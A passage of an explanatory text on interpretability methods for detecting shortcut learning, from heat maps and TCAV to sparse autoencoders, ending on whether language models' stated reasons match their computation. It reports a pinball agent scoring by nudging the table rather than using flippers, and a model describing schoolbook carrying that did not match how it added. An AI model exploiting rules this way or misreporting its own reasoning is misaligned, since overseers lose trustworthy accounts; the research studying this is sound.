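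Besides the tag, which most horse photographs lacked, the classifier relied on the hurdles at riding competitions. For boats it relied on water in the lower half of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". Its maps even gave negative scores to people and boats that blocked the view of the water.

Heat maps also suggested that the neural network did not rely on hurdles to find horses, although both classifiers did better on pictures that contained them. The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and this pose is a more likely reason for the network's better score.

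### Sorting thousands of heat maps

Finding the tag took people who looked at heat maps one by one. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, reduces that work by grouping similar heat maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed a map for every picture in a category and shrank each to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. They then linked each map to its most similar neighbours. Let $W$ be the table of links, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a diagonal table of how many links each map has. In its simplest form, the method computes the eigenvalues (characteristic numbers) of

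$$L = D - W.$$

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. In real data the groups usually touch, so the method looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. A person then examines a few maps from each group to see what they have in common.

For the Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag, because photographs of similar scenes look alike with or without a small tag in the corner.

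SpRAy also exposed a cue that people had missed when they inspected the neural network's heat maps for all 20 categories. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded rectangular ones by repeating the edge pixels, which usually produced plain blue bands in aeroplane pictures. In one small group of aeroplane heat maps, most of the relevance was on the top and bottom borders.

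To test the cue, they filled the borders in other ways. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score most, followed by a plain random colour and then sky blue. Plain sky-like borders raised the score on pictures without aeroplanes, especially when added at the top and bottom. This is good evidence that the borders influenced the network, but the network did not mainly depend on them, and most of its relevance for aeroplanes was still on the aeroplanes.

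SpRAy is better at finding cues that stay in one place. If a watermark moved around the picture, the heat maps would have little in common, and SpRAy might put them in different groups. The method also identifies only patterns, so a person must decide whether a pattern is a mistake.

### The pinball agent

Relevance maps can also reveal what a game-playing agent uses. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a neural network that played Atari's Video Pinball better than people do. In its maps, the flippers, the levers a player normally uses to keep the ball in play, had no relevance. The agent moved the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty.

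It first steered the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. During these passes, its relevance followed the icons that counted them. It then moved to a pipe at the top left and sent the ball through it for as long as possible.

Lapuschkin and colleagues accept that this was a rational way to score points under the software's rules. It is a shortcut only if the aim was to play real pinball, since a physical table would tilt after a few strong pushes. They argue that an observer would have needed to watch many more games to notice that the agent ignored the flippers. A log of its commands could have shown that it did not need them, but the maps showed which targets it was tracking.

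### Explanations in people's hands

A heat map is useful only if it helps someone make a better judgement. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier that sorted online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right for 94.0% of test messages, but LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right for only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. A version trained without many of these words was right for 88.6% of the messages and 69.0% of the web pages.

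Online workers saw explanations from both versions and usually picked the one that would do better outside the test. A simpler method that deleted influential words one at a time also worked well, though LIME did better. In another experiment, workers with no knowledge of machine learning marked words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Accuracy on the web pages had improved after three rounds, which took a worker about 11 minutes in total. This was a simple forerunner of training models on corrected explanations.

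In their best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations.

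| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study shows that people can recognize a simple, visible shortcut when an explanation points to it. It does not show that a real wolf detector failed in this way, though people often cite it as if it did. The same students answered both times, so part of the change may come from looking at the pictures again. The study also had no good classifier for comparison, so it does not show whether the explanations would have made students distrust a sound one too.

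In MIT News' *Explained*, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT warns that explanations make experts and non-experts overconfident in a system's advice. She thinks researchers should study how people use explanations as well as how to make them more accurate.

### Maps that survive random weights

An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, can outline an object without any information about the classifier. A heat map that outlines the object people would have used themselves may therefore convince them without showing what the classifier learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a test for heat-map methods that behave like edge detectors. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer. If the heat map stays much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned.

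The reasoning is clearest for a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its gradient explanation is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights must change the explanation. A companion test trains a network on shuffled labels. That network can only memorize its examples, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists the popular methods guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among those whose maps Adebayo and colleagues found to be independent of the model's weights and training data. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation so that only positive signals pass back through the network, producing sharp, attractive maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, among the methods it tested, those that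 leave gradients unmodified did respond to new weights, but that results depended on how the researchers chose the random numbers.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) raises a more basic objection. When a picture contains one object on a plain background, both a trained network and a random one may produce maps of that object, because there is nothing else to mark. Similar maps would then reflect the pictures as much as the method. The researchers instead made pictures with several objects and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the test, so guided backpropagation's earlier failure is weaker evidence against it than it first seemed.

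Passing the randomization test is also weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that used the network's weights to generate random dots would produce a new map for every set of weights, so it would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still uses the test, and treats low similarity between the maps before and after randomization as a sign that its maps show what the model uses. The result shows that the method is not just detecting edges, but not that the model uses the regions it marks.

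Even a sound relevance map is a single estimate. In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly switched off random parts of a network and computed a relevance map each time. For a picture of a castle, the standard map also gave positive relevance to a gas lamppost. A cautious version, which kept a pixel positive only if it was positive in 95% of the maps, excluded the lamppost. Replacing the pixels that the cautious maps ranked highest also lowered the network's score faster than replacing those that the standard map ranked highest. So some of what a standard map marks may be noise, and a user who sees only one map cannot tell which parts.

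### Tests with a known answer

Checking an explanation directly requires knowing what the model used to make its decision. In MIT News' *Explained*, Yilun Zhou, who studies explanation methods, points out that this makes the usual check circular, because people want the explanation when they don't know how the model works. One way to avoid this is to build a model that relies on a cue known in advance.

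Ribeiro and colleagues did this with product review classifiers that could use at most ten words per review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Deleting one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing a single word often left the answer unchanged. The pictures with digits and shapes provide a similar check for images, and the maps correctly marked the object that determined the label.

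These results are encouraging, but only for easy cases. The review classifiers were simple enough to interpret without LIME, and the digits and shapes were in separate places. A method that passes these tests may not work on a network that mixes many overlapping cues, but there would be little reason to trust one that failed them.

Planted cues also give the person using the explanation an unrealistic advantage. In one simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words that were linked to the label in the training data but not in the test data. They built pairs of classifiers whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 points on data with the link and by at least five points on data without it. LIME helped a simulated user choose the better classifier, but that user recognized every artificial word that appeared in an explanation. Real users would have to realize for themselves that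 a word or a patch was suspicious, which is easy with snow but much harder with a collarbone near the top of an X-ray.

Some cues don't correspond to any patch of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". LIME cannot express this explanation because hiding patches doesn't remove the sepia tone from the rest of the image. Blur, contrast and a scanner's colour calibration raise the same difficulty. The limitation arguably lies in the choice of parts, since someone who suspected the tone could score "sepia" as a part of its own, but they would then be supplying the idea that the explanation was meant to provide.

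### Different models with the same scores

Shapley values also have a mathematical limit that better estimates would not remove. The horse example involved four outputs, one for each combination of tag and horse, but the explanation contains only two numbers. Other classifiers can therefore have exactly the same Shapley values.

| "Horse" score with | Original example | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
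|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tag only | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Horse only | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shapley value of the tag | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the horse | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Drop when the tag is removed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Removing the tag leaves one classifier fairly confident that the image contains a horse but lowers another's confidence to 0.1. These different responses can't be predicted from the Shapley values. The same argument applies to any method whose scores are weighted sums of the model's outputs, because $n$ parts have $2^n$ combinations but the method gives only $n$ scores.

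The effect of small changes is even harder to predict from these scores, which use only the outputs with the tag fully visible or fully hidden. A flexible network could respond in any way to a half-faded tag without changing the scores, so they cannot show whether fading the tag slightly would raise or lower the "horse" score.

Both arguments assume that the model could be almost any function, but real models may be simpler. If the effects of the tag and the horse add up, each Shapley value equals the drop in the model's output from removing that part, and the ambiguity disappears. A method can also report how parts interact, though this makes the explanation longer. Someone who wants to know what happens when the tag disappears can erase it and run the model again, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. The limit applies when people infer the answer from the scores instead of testing it.

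### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Recent methods use attribution in a more structured way. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) start with a suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex, and compare heat maps from three models: the audited model, trained on skewed data; a reference model, trained for the same task on roughly balanced data; and an attribute model, trained to predict the suspected attribute.

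For each picture, the method divides the three maps into a grid and ranks the cells. Let $a$, $b$ and $s$ be the rankings from the audited, reference and attribute models. It uses $b$ to predict both $a$ and $s$ by linear regression, and keeps what is left over:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \text{corr}\big(a - \hat a(b),\; s - \hat s(b)\big).$$

A high value means that the audited model and the attribute model give weight to the same places, beyond what the task itself explains. The cells' shares of this correlation form a "shortcut map". Exchanging the roles of $b$ and $s$ gives a "task map". The method then groups pictures with similar maps. It builds on OSCAR, a 2025 method that averaged over the whole dataset and so could hide a shortcut that affected only some pictures.

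Achara and colleagues deliberately skewed the training data of five image collections. In chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the attribute was sex, the task maps marked the lungs and the shortcut maps marked the shadow of the breasts or areas below the lungs. In portraits, where the task was to recognize blond hair, the task maps marked the area around the hair and the shortcut maps were concentrated on the lower part of the picture. In one group, most of the ten most typical portraits showed blond men, who were rare in the training data, and the model got nine of the ten wrong. Across the collections, when pictures were ranked by risk using the groups, the riskiest fifth contained far more than a fifth of the errors. But to rank the risk, the researchers first needed correct labels for the other half of the test pictures.

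They also hid an eighth of each picture to test whether the maps marked the right places. The table shows, in percentage points, how this changed vision transformers' accuracy gap between the best and worst of the four combinations of label and attribute. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

| Collection (task, attribute) | Shortcut areas hidden | Task areas hidden | Random areas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
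| CelebA (blond hair, gender) | +4.4 | +50.7 | +8.8 |
| CheXpert (fluid around lungs, sex) | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Waterbirds (bird type, background) | +0.9 | +40.3 | +12.3 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour, medical centre) | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| ISIC2019 (melanoma, image source) | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Hiding the task areas lowered accuracy more than hiding random areas in all five cases, so the task maps found evidence that the models relied on. The shortcut maps worked less well. If hiding the marked areas removed the shortcut, the gap should have narrowed, but it narrowed clearly only for the chest X-rays. In the skin pictures (ISIC2019), hiding the task areas narrowed the gap as much as hiding the shortcut areas did. For the birds, covering an eighth of the picture leaves plenty of background. In the tissue and skin pictures, the source may show in the staining, colour or resolution of the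 whole image, which leaves no single area to cover.

Changing the network's internal signals worked better. Achara and colleagues weakened the signals from shortcut areas and strengthened those from task areas, which narrowed the gap by 3 to 13 points in the vision transformers. Weakening signals in shuffled locations was mostly neutral or harmful, so location seems to matter. But the comparison is imperfect because the shuffled version didn't also strengthen signals.

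This improves on inspecting one map at a time because it can separate several patterns within a dataset and connect them to errors. But it requires labels for a suspected attribute and balanced data for two more models. Achara and colleagues also warn that a bright cell in their shortcut map is not proof of a cause. It can mark a place that both models ranked lower than expected.

### Where, what and why

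A heat map shows only which parts of one input get credit for one output, under one method's definition of credit. If the cue is a tag in the corner or a metal token on an X-ray, the map is almost enough to identify it, and one edit to the image can confirm it.

A saliency map is much less helpful when several cues share the same pixels. For the cat with elephant skin, a map that covers the animal is consistent with a network that uses shape, texture, or both. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the network on pictures that vary one property while keeping its location the same. They can also use concept-based explanations to look for properties such as "striped" in the network's internal activations.

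Knowing which part of the input a model used also does not explain why the model came to use it. The reason is usually how people collected the data. The model relied on the horse tag because many of the horse photographs came from one website, and a heat map of a single picture could not have shown that.

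## Reading a model's internal representations

Methods that look inside a network try to identify what property of a picture it responds to, such as stripes or fur, as well as where in the picture that property is. They examine the network's activations, which are the numbers each layer computes from an input. If "striped" corresponds to a recognizable pattern in those numbers, researchers can look for the pattern and test whether it affects the network's answer.

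### Concepts as directions

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to a network that recognizes zebras, a researcher collects photographs of striped things and random photographs, and records the activations each one produces in one layer. These activations place each photograph at a point in a space with one axis per unit. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

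The researcher then measures how the "zebra" score changes when a picture's activations move slightly in that direction. With $f(x)$ for the activations that picture $x$ produces, and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v.$$

Suppose the layer has two units, the gradient $\nabla h$ is $(2, -1)$ and $v$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The sensitivity $S(x)$ is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive $S(x)$. *α-TCAV* (2026) interprets values near 1 as a mostly positive influence, values near 0.5 as neutral and values near 0 as mostly negative. Because only the sign counts, a tiny positive effect on every picture also gives a score of 1.

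Any set of pictures produces a direction, even if the pictures have nothing in common. So Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This check ruled out "dotted", which had seemed important for zebras.

In two widely used image networks, the method linked "red" to fire engines and "female" to aprons. It also linked "arms" to dumbbells, using only 30 pictures for each concept. Nobody had trained the networks to recognize these concepts, so a researcher can test a new suspicion without retraining the network.

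Kim and colleagues tested TCAV in a setting where they could estimate the right answer. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, with captions that were wrong to different degrees. They then removed the captions to see how much each network depended on the picture itself. TCAV scores closely tracked the results. To test heat maps, they showed fifty online workers heat maps of the captioned pictures from two of the networks and asked them to rate how important the picture and the caption were. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

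### Information that a network does not use

A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, shows only whether the property can be read there, not whether it affects the model's answer. Suppose one unit in a layer records an animal's shape, another records the background, and the later layers multiply the second unit by zero. A probe could then read the background perfectly even though the background has no effect on the answer. The probes used to look for signs of mirages had this limit too.

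An intervention changes an activation and observes what happens to the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the indirect effect of an activation $a$ as

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x \mid \text{do}(a = a')\big) - m(x),$$

where $m$ is a measure of the output and $a'$ is the value that the activation takes on a second input. In their example, the first input is "The teacher" and the second is "The teachers", and $m$ is the model's preference for "are" over "is". The researcher runs the model on "The teacher" but replaces one activation with its value from "The teachers". If the preference shifts strongly towards "are", that activation influences the choice of verb.

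This is a counterfactual test inside the network. It has the same weakness as covering part of a picture with grey, because an artificial combination of activations may be unlike anything the later layers processed in training.

Unlike a probe, TCAV measures a concept's effect on the output, but it uses a direction found by a classifier. If two concepts usually occur together, that direction can mix them. Suppose a skin-cancer network responds to the round frame of a microscope lens and ignores timestamps, but most of the example pictures with timestamps also show the frame. The "timestamp" direction might then be $(0.6, 0.8)$, where the first component represents the frame and the second the timestamp. If the gradient is $(1, 0)$ for every picture, because only the frame matters, the sensitivity to "timestamp" is always 0.6, so every picture gives a positive result for a concept the network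 does not use.

### Separating related concepts

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, tackle this problem by considering all the suspected concepts together. ICON divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts, the outcome that the model predicts, and a remainder that none of them explains:

$$\sum_k \text{share}(c_k) + \text{share}(y) + \text{unexplained} = 1.$$

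The method first finds combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of activations. Within each combination, it credits any variation that concepts share to the strongest one. Suppose a layer's activations follow a person's sex exactly, and income has a correlation of 0.6 with sex. Income alone would explain $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the variation in activations, but the method credits all of it to sex and none to income.

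Rane and colleagues tested the method on skin-cancer networks by adding an artificial microscope frame to some pictures of melanoma. They trained one network without these pictures and another with the frame in 40% of the melanoma pictures. When given pictures with the frame, both networks represented it in their early layers. The first filtered it out in later layers, while the second retained it up to the output. A probe on an early layer could therefore detect the frame in a network that did not use it.

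The researchers then audited the first network on sets of pictures in which the correlation between the frame and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The network was the same each time, so its reliance on the frame could not have changed. ICON gave the frame less than 1% of the importance assigned to the listed concepts in the last two layers. The probe's figure rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%. In a similar test with timestamps, which neither network had seen in training, the figure from one version of concept activation vectors varied between 0.5% and 11%.

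Two studies of brain scans are closer to how researchers would use the method. A network trained to distinguish binge drinkers from other people was right 60.0% of the time, where chance was 50%. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a probe also ranked several health measures highly. When the researchers retrained the network on people for whom sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. This supports ICON's attribution, though training on fewer people could explain some of the drop.

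The other network estimated people's ages with an average error of 2.89 years. Apart from age, the probe ranked employment status highest, which is unsurprising because older people are more likely to have retired. ICON gave employment status almost no importance, and a statistical test that accounted for age and the other concepts showed no reliable link between employment status and the network's estimates. ICON attributed about 77% of the variation in the output to age and left about 22% unexplained.

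The rule for overlaps reduces false alarms, but it is a convention. If a network uses two related cues, the weaker one may get too little credit. Including the outcome as a concept can also hide a shortcut that almost always accompanies it, because the outcome may be credited with the part they share. Rane and colleagues advise users to confirm ICON's suggestions with other tests. The method assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions, so an unexplained remainder may mean that this assumption is wrong or that the list lacks an important concept.

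### Neurons that respond to the cue

If a cue had its own neurons, removing them might remove the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this with a "neuron spurious score". For each of $N$ pictures, they computed a heat map for one neuron and kept the pixels it marked most strongly. With $B_{ij}$ for the pixels marked for neuron $i$ in picture $j$, and $M_j$ for the pixels that the cue covers, the score is

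$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{|B_{ij} \cap M_j|}{|B_{ij}|}.$$

If 150 of a neuron's 200 marked pixels lie on the cue, that picture contributes 0.75 to the neuron's score. The researchers averaged these values over 50 training pictures and called a score above 0.7 high and a score below 0.2 low.

One task was to distinguish harmless skin spots from malignant ones. Nearly half of the training pictures of harmless spots contained a coloured calibration patch, and none of the malignant ones did. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, neurons in the last layer before the output had scores from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons consistently responded to the patch and others to the skin spot, while neurons with mid-range scores switched between the two from picture to picture.

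Disconnecting the high-scoring neurons raised accuracy on the worst group, malignant spots with an inserted patch, only from 37% to 40%. Retraining just the final layer on balanced data, which does not alter the neurons, raised it to 71%. The average score of the neurons in use barely changed. How the network combines its neurons therefore matters more than whether a few of them respond to the patch.

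Le and colleagues removed a larger part of ResNet-18 by searching for a smaller network inside it, using only training images without patches. The resulting network treated malignant spots with and without patches more alike, but its accuracy on malignant spots without patches fell from 57% to 49%. The connections that detected the patches had also helped to detect cancer, which limits any repair that works by deleting connections.

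Vision transformers had no clear group of patch neurons. On the skin pictures, the transformer ViT-B/16 had an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.40 for ResNet-18. But ViT-B/16's accuracy in the worst group was only 16%, so its lower score doesn't mean it relied less on the calibration patch. Its neurons respond to wider areas of the picture, and some of the units that exchange information between parts of the picture linked the skin spot with the calibration patch.

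The score also depends on the size of the cue. A neuron that marked pixels at random would score about 0.1 for a patch covering a tenth of the picture and about 0.8 for a background covering four fifths of it, so scores for different kinds of cue are hard to compare. The method also requires someone to outline the cue first.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller-purpose network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activations $x$ as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

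$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i.$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and the sum, while a penalty keeps most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero. Training uses no predefined list of concepts, so people work out what each feature represents afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most.

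Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with 64 times as many features as there were activations. They estimated each feature's indirect effect on a given behaviour, then kept the features with large effects and the connections between them, which they call a sparse feature circuit. For choosing between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The comparison is biased towards the circuits because some of their components are leftover terms, which contain whatever the autoencoders failed to separate. These terms made up 1% to 15% of the variation in activations.

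### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The main practical test of these circuits used short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier could label every training example correctly by recognizing either gender or profession, and nothing in the examples indicated which one the researchers wanted.

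*Bias in Bios* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that classifiers could still identify a person's gender from the biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time after explicit indicators such as "she" were removed.

Marks and colleagues instead edited the model's internal features, using a method they call SHIFT. They first found the circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's answers. They inspected each feature by hand, looking at the texts that activated it and the words it made more likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted language associated with women, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

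The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the output was the profession associated with the person's gender in training, so 50% means no overall link between gender and output.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
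| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Gender still predicted every training label, but the classifier did not return to using it because the features that carried most of that information were gone. Removing the same number of neurons was much less effective, even though the researchers chose the neurons with labels that SHIFT did not use.

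The people who judged the features knew that the classifier was supposed to recognize professions, which the training examples alone could not show. SHIFT is therefore useful when no balanced data exist, but its result depends on human judgement. Gender is easy to recognize in a list of features, but a hospital's scanner settings might not be. Checking features by hand also takes longer when a circuit has thousands of them.

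Later work has repeated the test beyond Pythia-70M. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for three language models, using a faster way to find the important features. Its method matched SHIFT's accuracy on professions with fewer features. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related approach for fields such as medicine, where retraining a model or labelling more data is often impractical.

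### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

SHIFT succeeded on one task, so Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They trained some probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and others on features from sparse autoencoders. If those features correspond to real concepts, they should help most when examples are scarce or labels are unreliable.

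Autoencoder features did not help on average, even under those conditions. In direct comparisons with plenty of data, probes on these features beat ordinary probes on only 2.2% of the datasets. Combining features from every word of a text, instead of using only the last, seemed to raise this to 19.6%. But that increase came largely from a weak comparison, and the figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine words too.

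The features could also be narrower than their descriptions. One feature seemed to represent mentions of living rooms, and identified English texts containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. Another feature picked out texts about Italy, but its automatically generated description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who relied on that description alone to decide whether to remove the feature could easily make a mistake.

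In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, an autoencoder feature that responded mainly to full stops separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often in a space. The researchers found this surface cue through the autoencoder, but they later found that an ordinary probe could reveal it too. When they ran the probe on a large collection of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

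*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions partly frozen at their random starting values. Earlier tests randomized networks in a similar way to check heat maps. When a probe could use five features, the partly random versions scored only 3% to 8% below the fully trained ones. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the concepts the model uses.

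These results don't refute SHIFT, because an ordinary probe needs labels for the property it is looking for, and SHIFT had no gender labels. Kantamneni and colleagues also note that a probe gives one overall direction, while an autoencoder can offer several features to inspect. But the results do weaken the assumption that a feature with a convincing description is one of the model's real concepts. The evidence for SHIFT comes from how the classifier behaved after the edit, so it would be just as strong if some of the descriptions were wrong.

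### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

A model can learn shortcuts before anyone chooses a task for it. An unsupervised model learns from unlabelled data, for example by placing similar pictures close together, and developers then build classifiers on its representations. In *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) found that such a model could treat two chest X-rays as similar because of text printed on them. They also found that a system for spotting faulty products relied on fine-grained noise in the images, which can disappear when someone changes how the software resizes pictures.

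Such a fault can spread to every classifier that uses the same representation. It is also harder to notice, because there are no labels yet to check the model's mistakes against.

### Building models that people can read

All these methods try to interpret a network after training. Kim and colleagues describe the alternative, using only models that are interpretable by design, but note that this can be a burden for someone who already has an accurate network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that if an explanation always agreed with the original model, the two would be equivalent and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user may not know which. For decisions about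 bail or medical treatment, she would use a model whose actual calculation people can follow.

A concept bottleneck model applies this idea to complicated inputs such as images. It makes its prediction in two steps:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c).$$

The first part, $g$, estimates concepts that people have chosen, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape. The second part, $h$, predicts the species from those estimates alone. If $g$ labels a black wing as brown, a person can correct the concept and see how the prediction changes. TCAV can only test whether "wing colour" influences an ordinary network, whereas this model has to base its prediction on the listed concepts.

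Information can still leak around the bottleneck. Suppose $g$ gives "white wings" a probability of 0.9 when a white-winged bird is on water and 0.8 when it is on land. Both estimates are correct when read as "yes", but $h$ can use the difference to recover the background. Training $g$ and $h$ together encourages this whenever the background helps predict the species. Rounding each estimate to yes or no blocks this route, but it can lower accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. $g$ can also learn a shortcut, such as inferring webbed feet from water when the feet are hidden.

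In their test with biographies, Marks and colleagues included a method based on concept bottlenecks, which classified each person using only how closely the model's representation matched a set of chosen concepts. It got 83.3% of professions right, compared with 61.9% for the original classifier. Restricting the classifier to these concepts reduced its use of gender but didn't eliminate it, as its answers still matched gender 60.1% of the time.

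Researchers disagree about how much accuracy interpretable models lose. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth for data made up of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions, where simple models often do as well as complicated ones. Accuracy is harder to maintain when the data are pixels. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks for grading knee X-rays and identifying birds, but their models needed training pictures with concept labels. The BagNets, which people can inspect patch by patch, scored a few points below an ordinary network on ImageNet.

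The size of the loss also depends on the test set. An interpretable model that avoids a shortcut, as the shape rule for cows and camels did, will score worse on any test set where the shortcut still works.

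## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

People can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, which takes far less work than inspecting its features. The reply is usually fluent and sensible, but the model writes it as it writes everything else, one word or word fragment at a time, and does not have to draw on any record of the calculations behind the earlier answer.

Training rarely involves checking a model's explanation against the calculations that produced its answer. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which contains many accounts of how people solve problems. Developers then often train it on people's choices between responses. Someone comparing two explanations can see which is clearer and more plausible, but not which one matches what happened inside the network. The text-only model that answered questions about X-rays without having the images showed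 that a convincing explanation may not require the evidence it discusses.

### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

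Carrying is a correct way to add the numbers, but apparently not the way the model added them. Human writing often describes carrying, whereas the model's own method emerged in training without anyone describing it. The researchers' account of that method is approximate, because they traced it through a simplified substitute for parts of the network.

People also sincerely give wrong reasons for what they do, which is often called confabulation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it directly.

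Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases name a plausible cause instead of observing the real one. Similarly, the model in the addition example gave a standard explanation that did not match its calculation, but this does not show that the same mechanism produces both kinds of explanation. The comparison is also weaker for reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because that text can affect the answer, while the shoppers were explaining a choice they had already made.

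### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did so.

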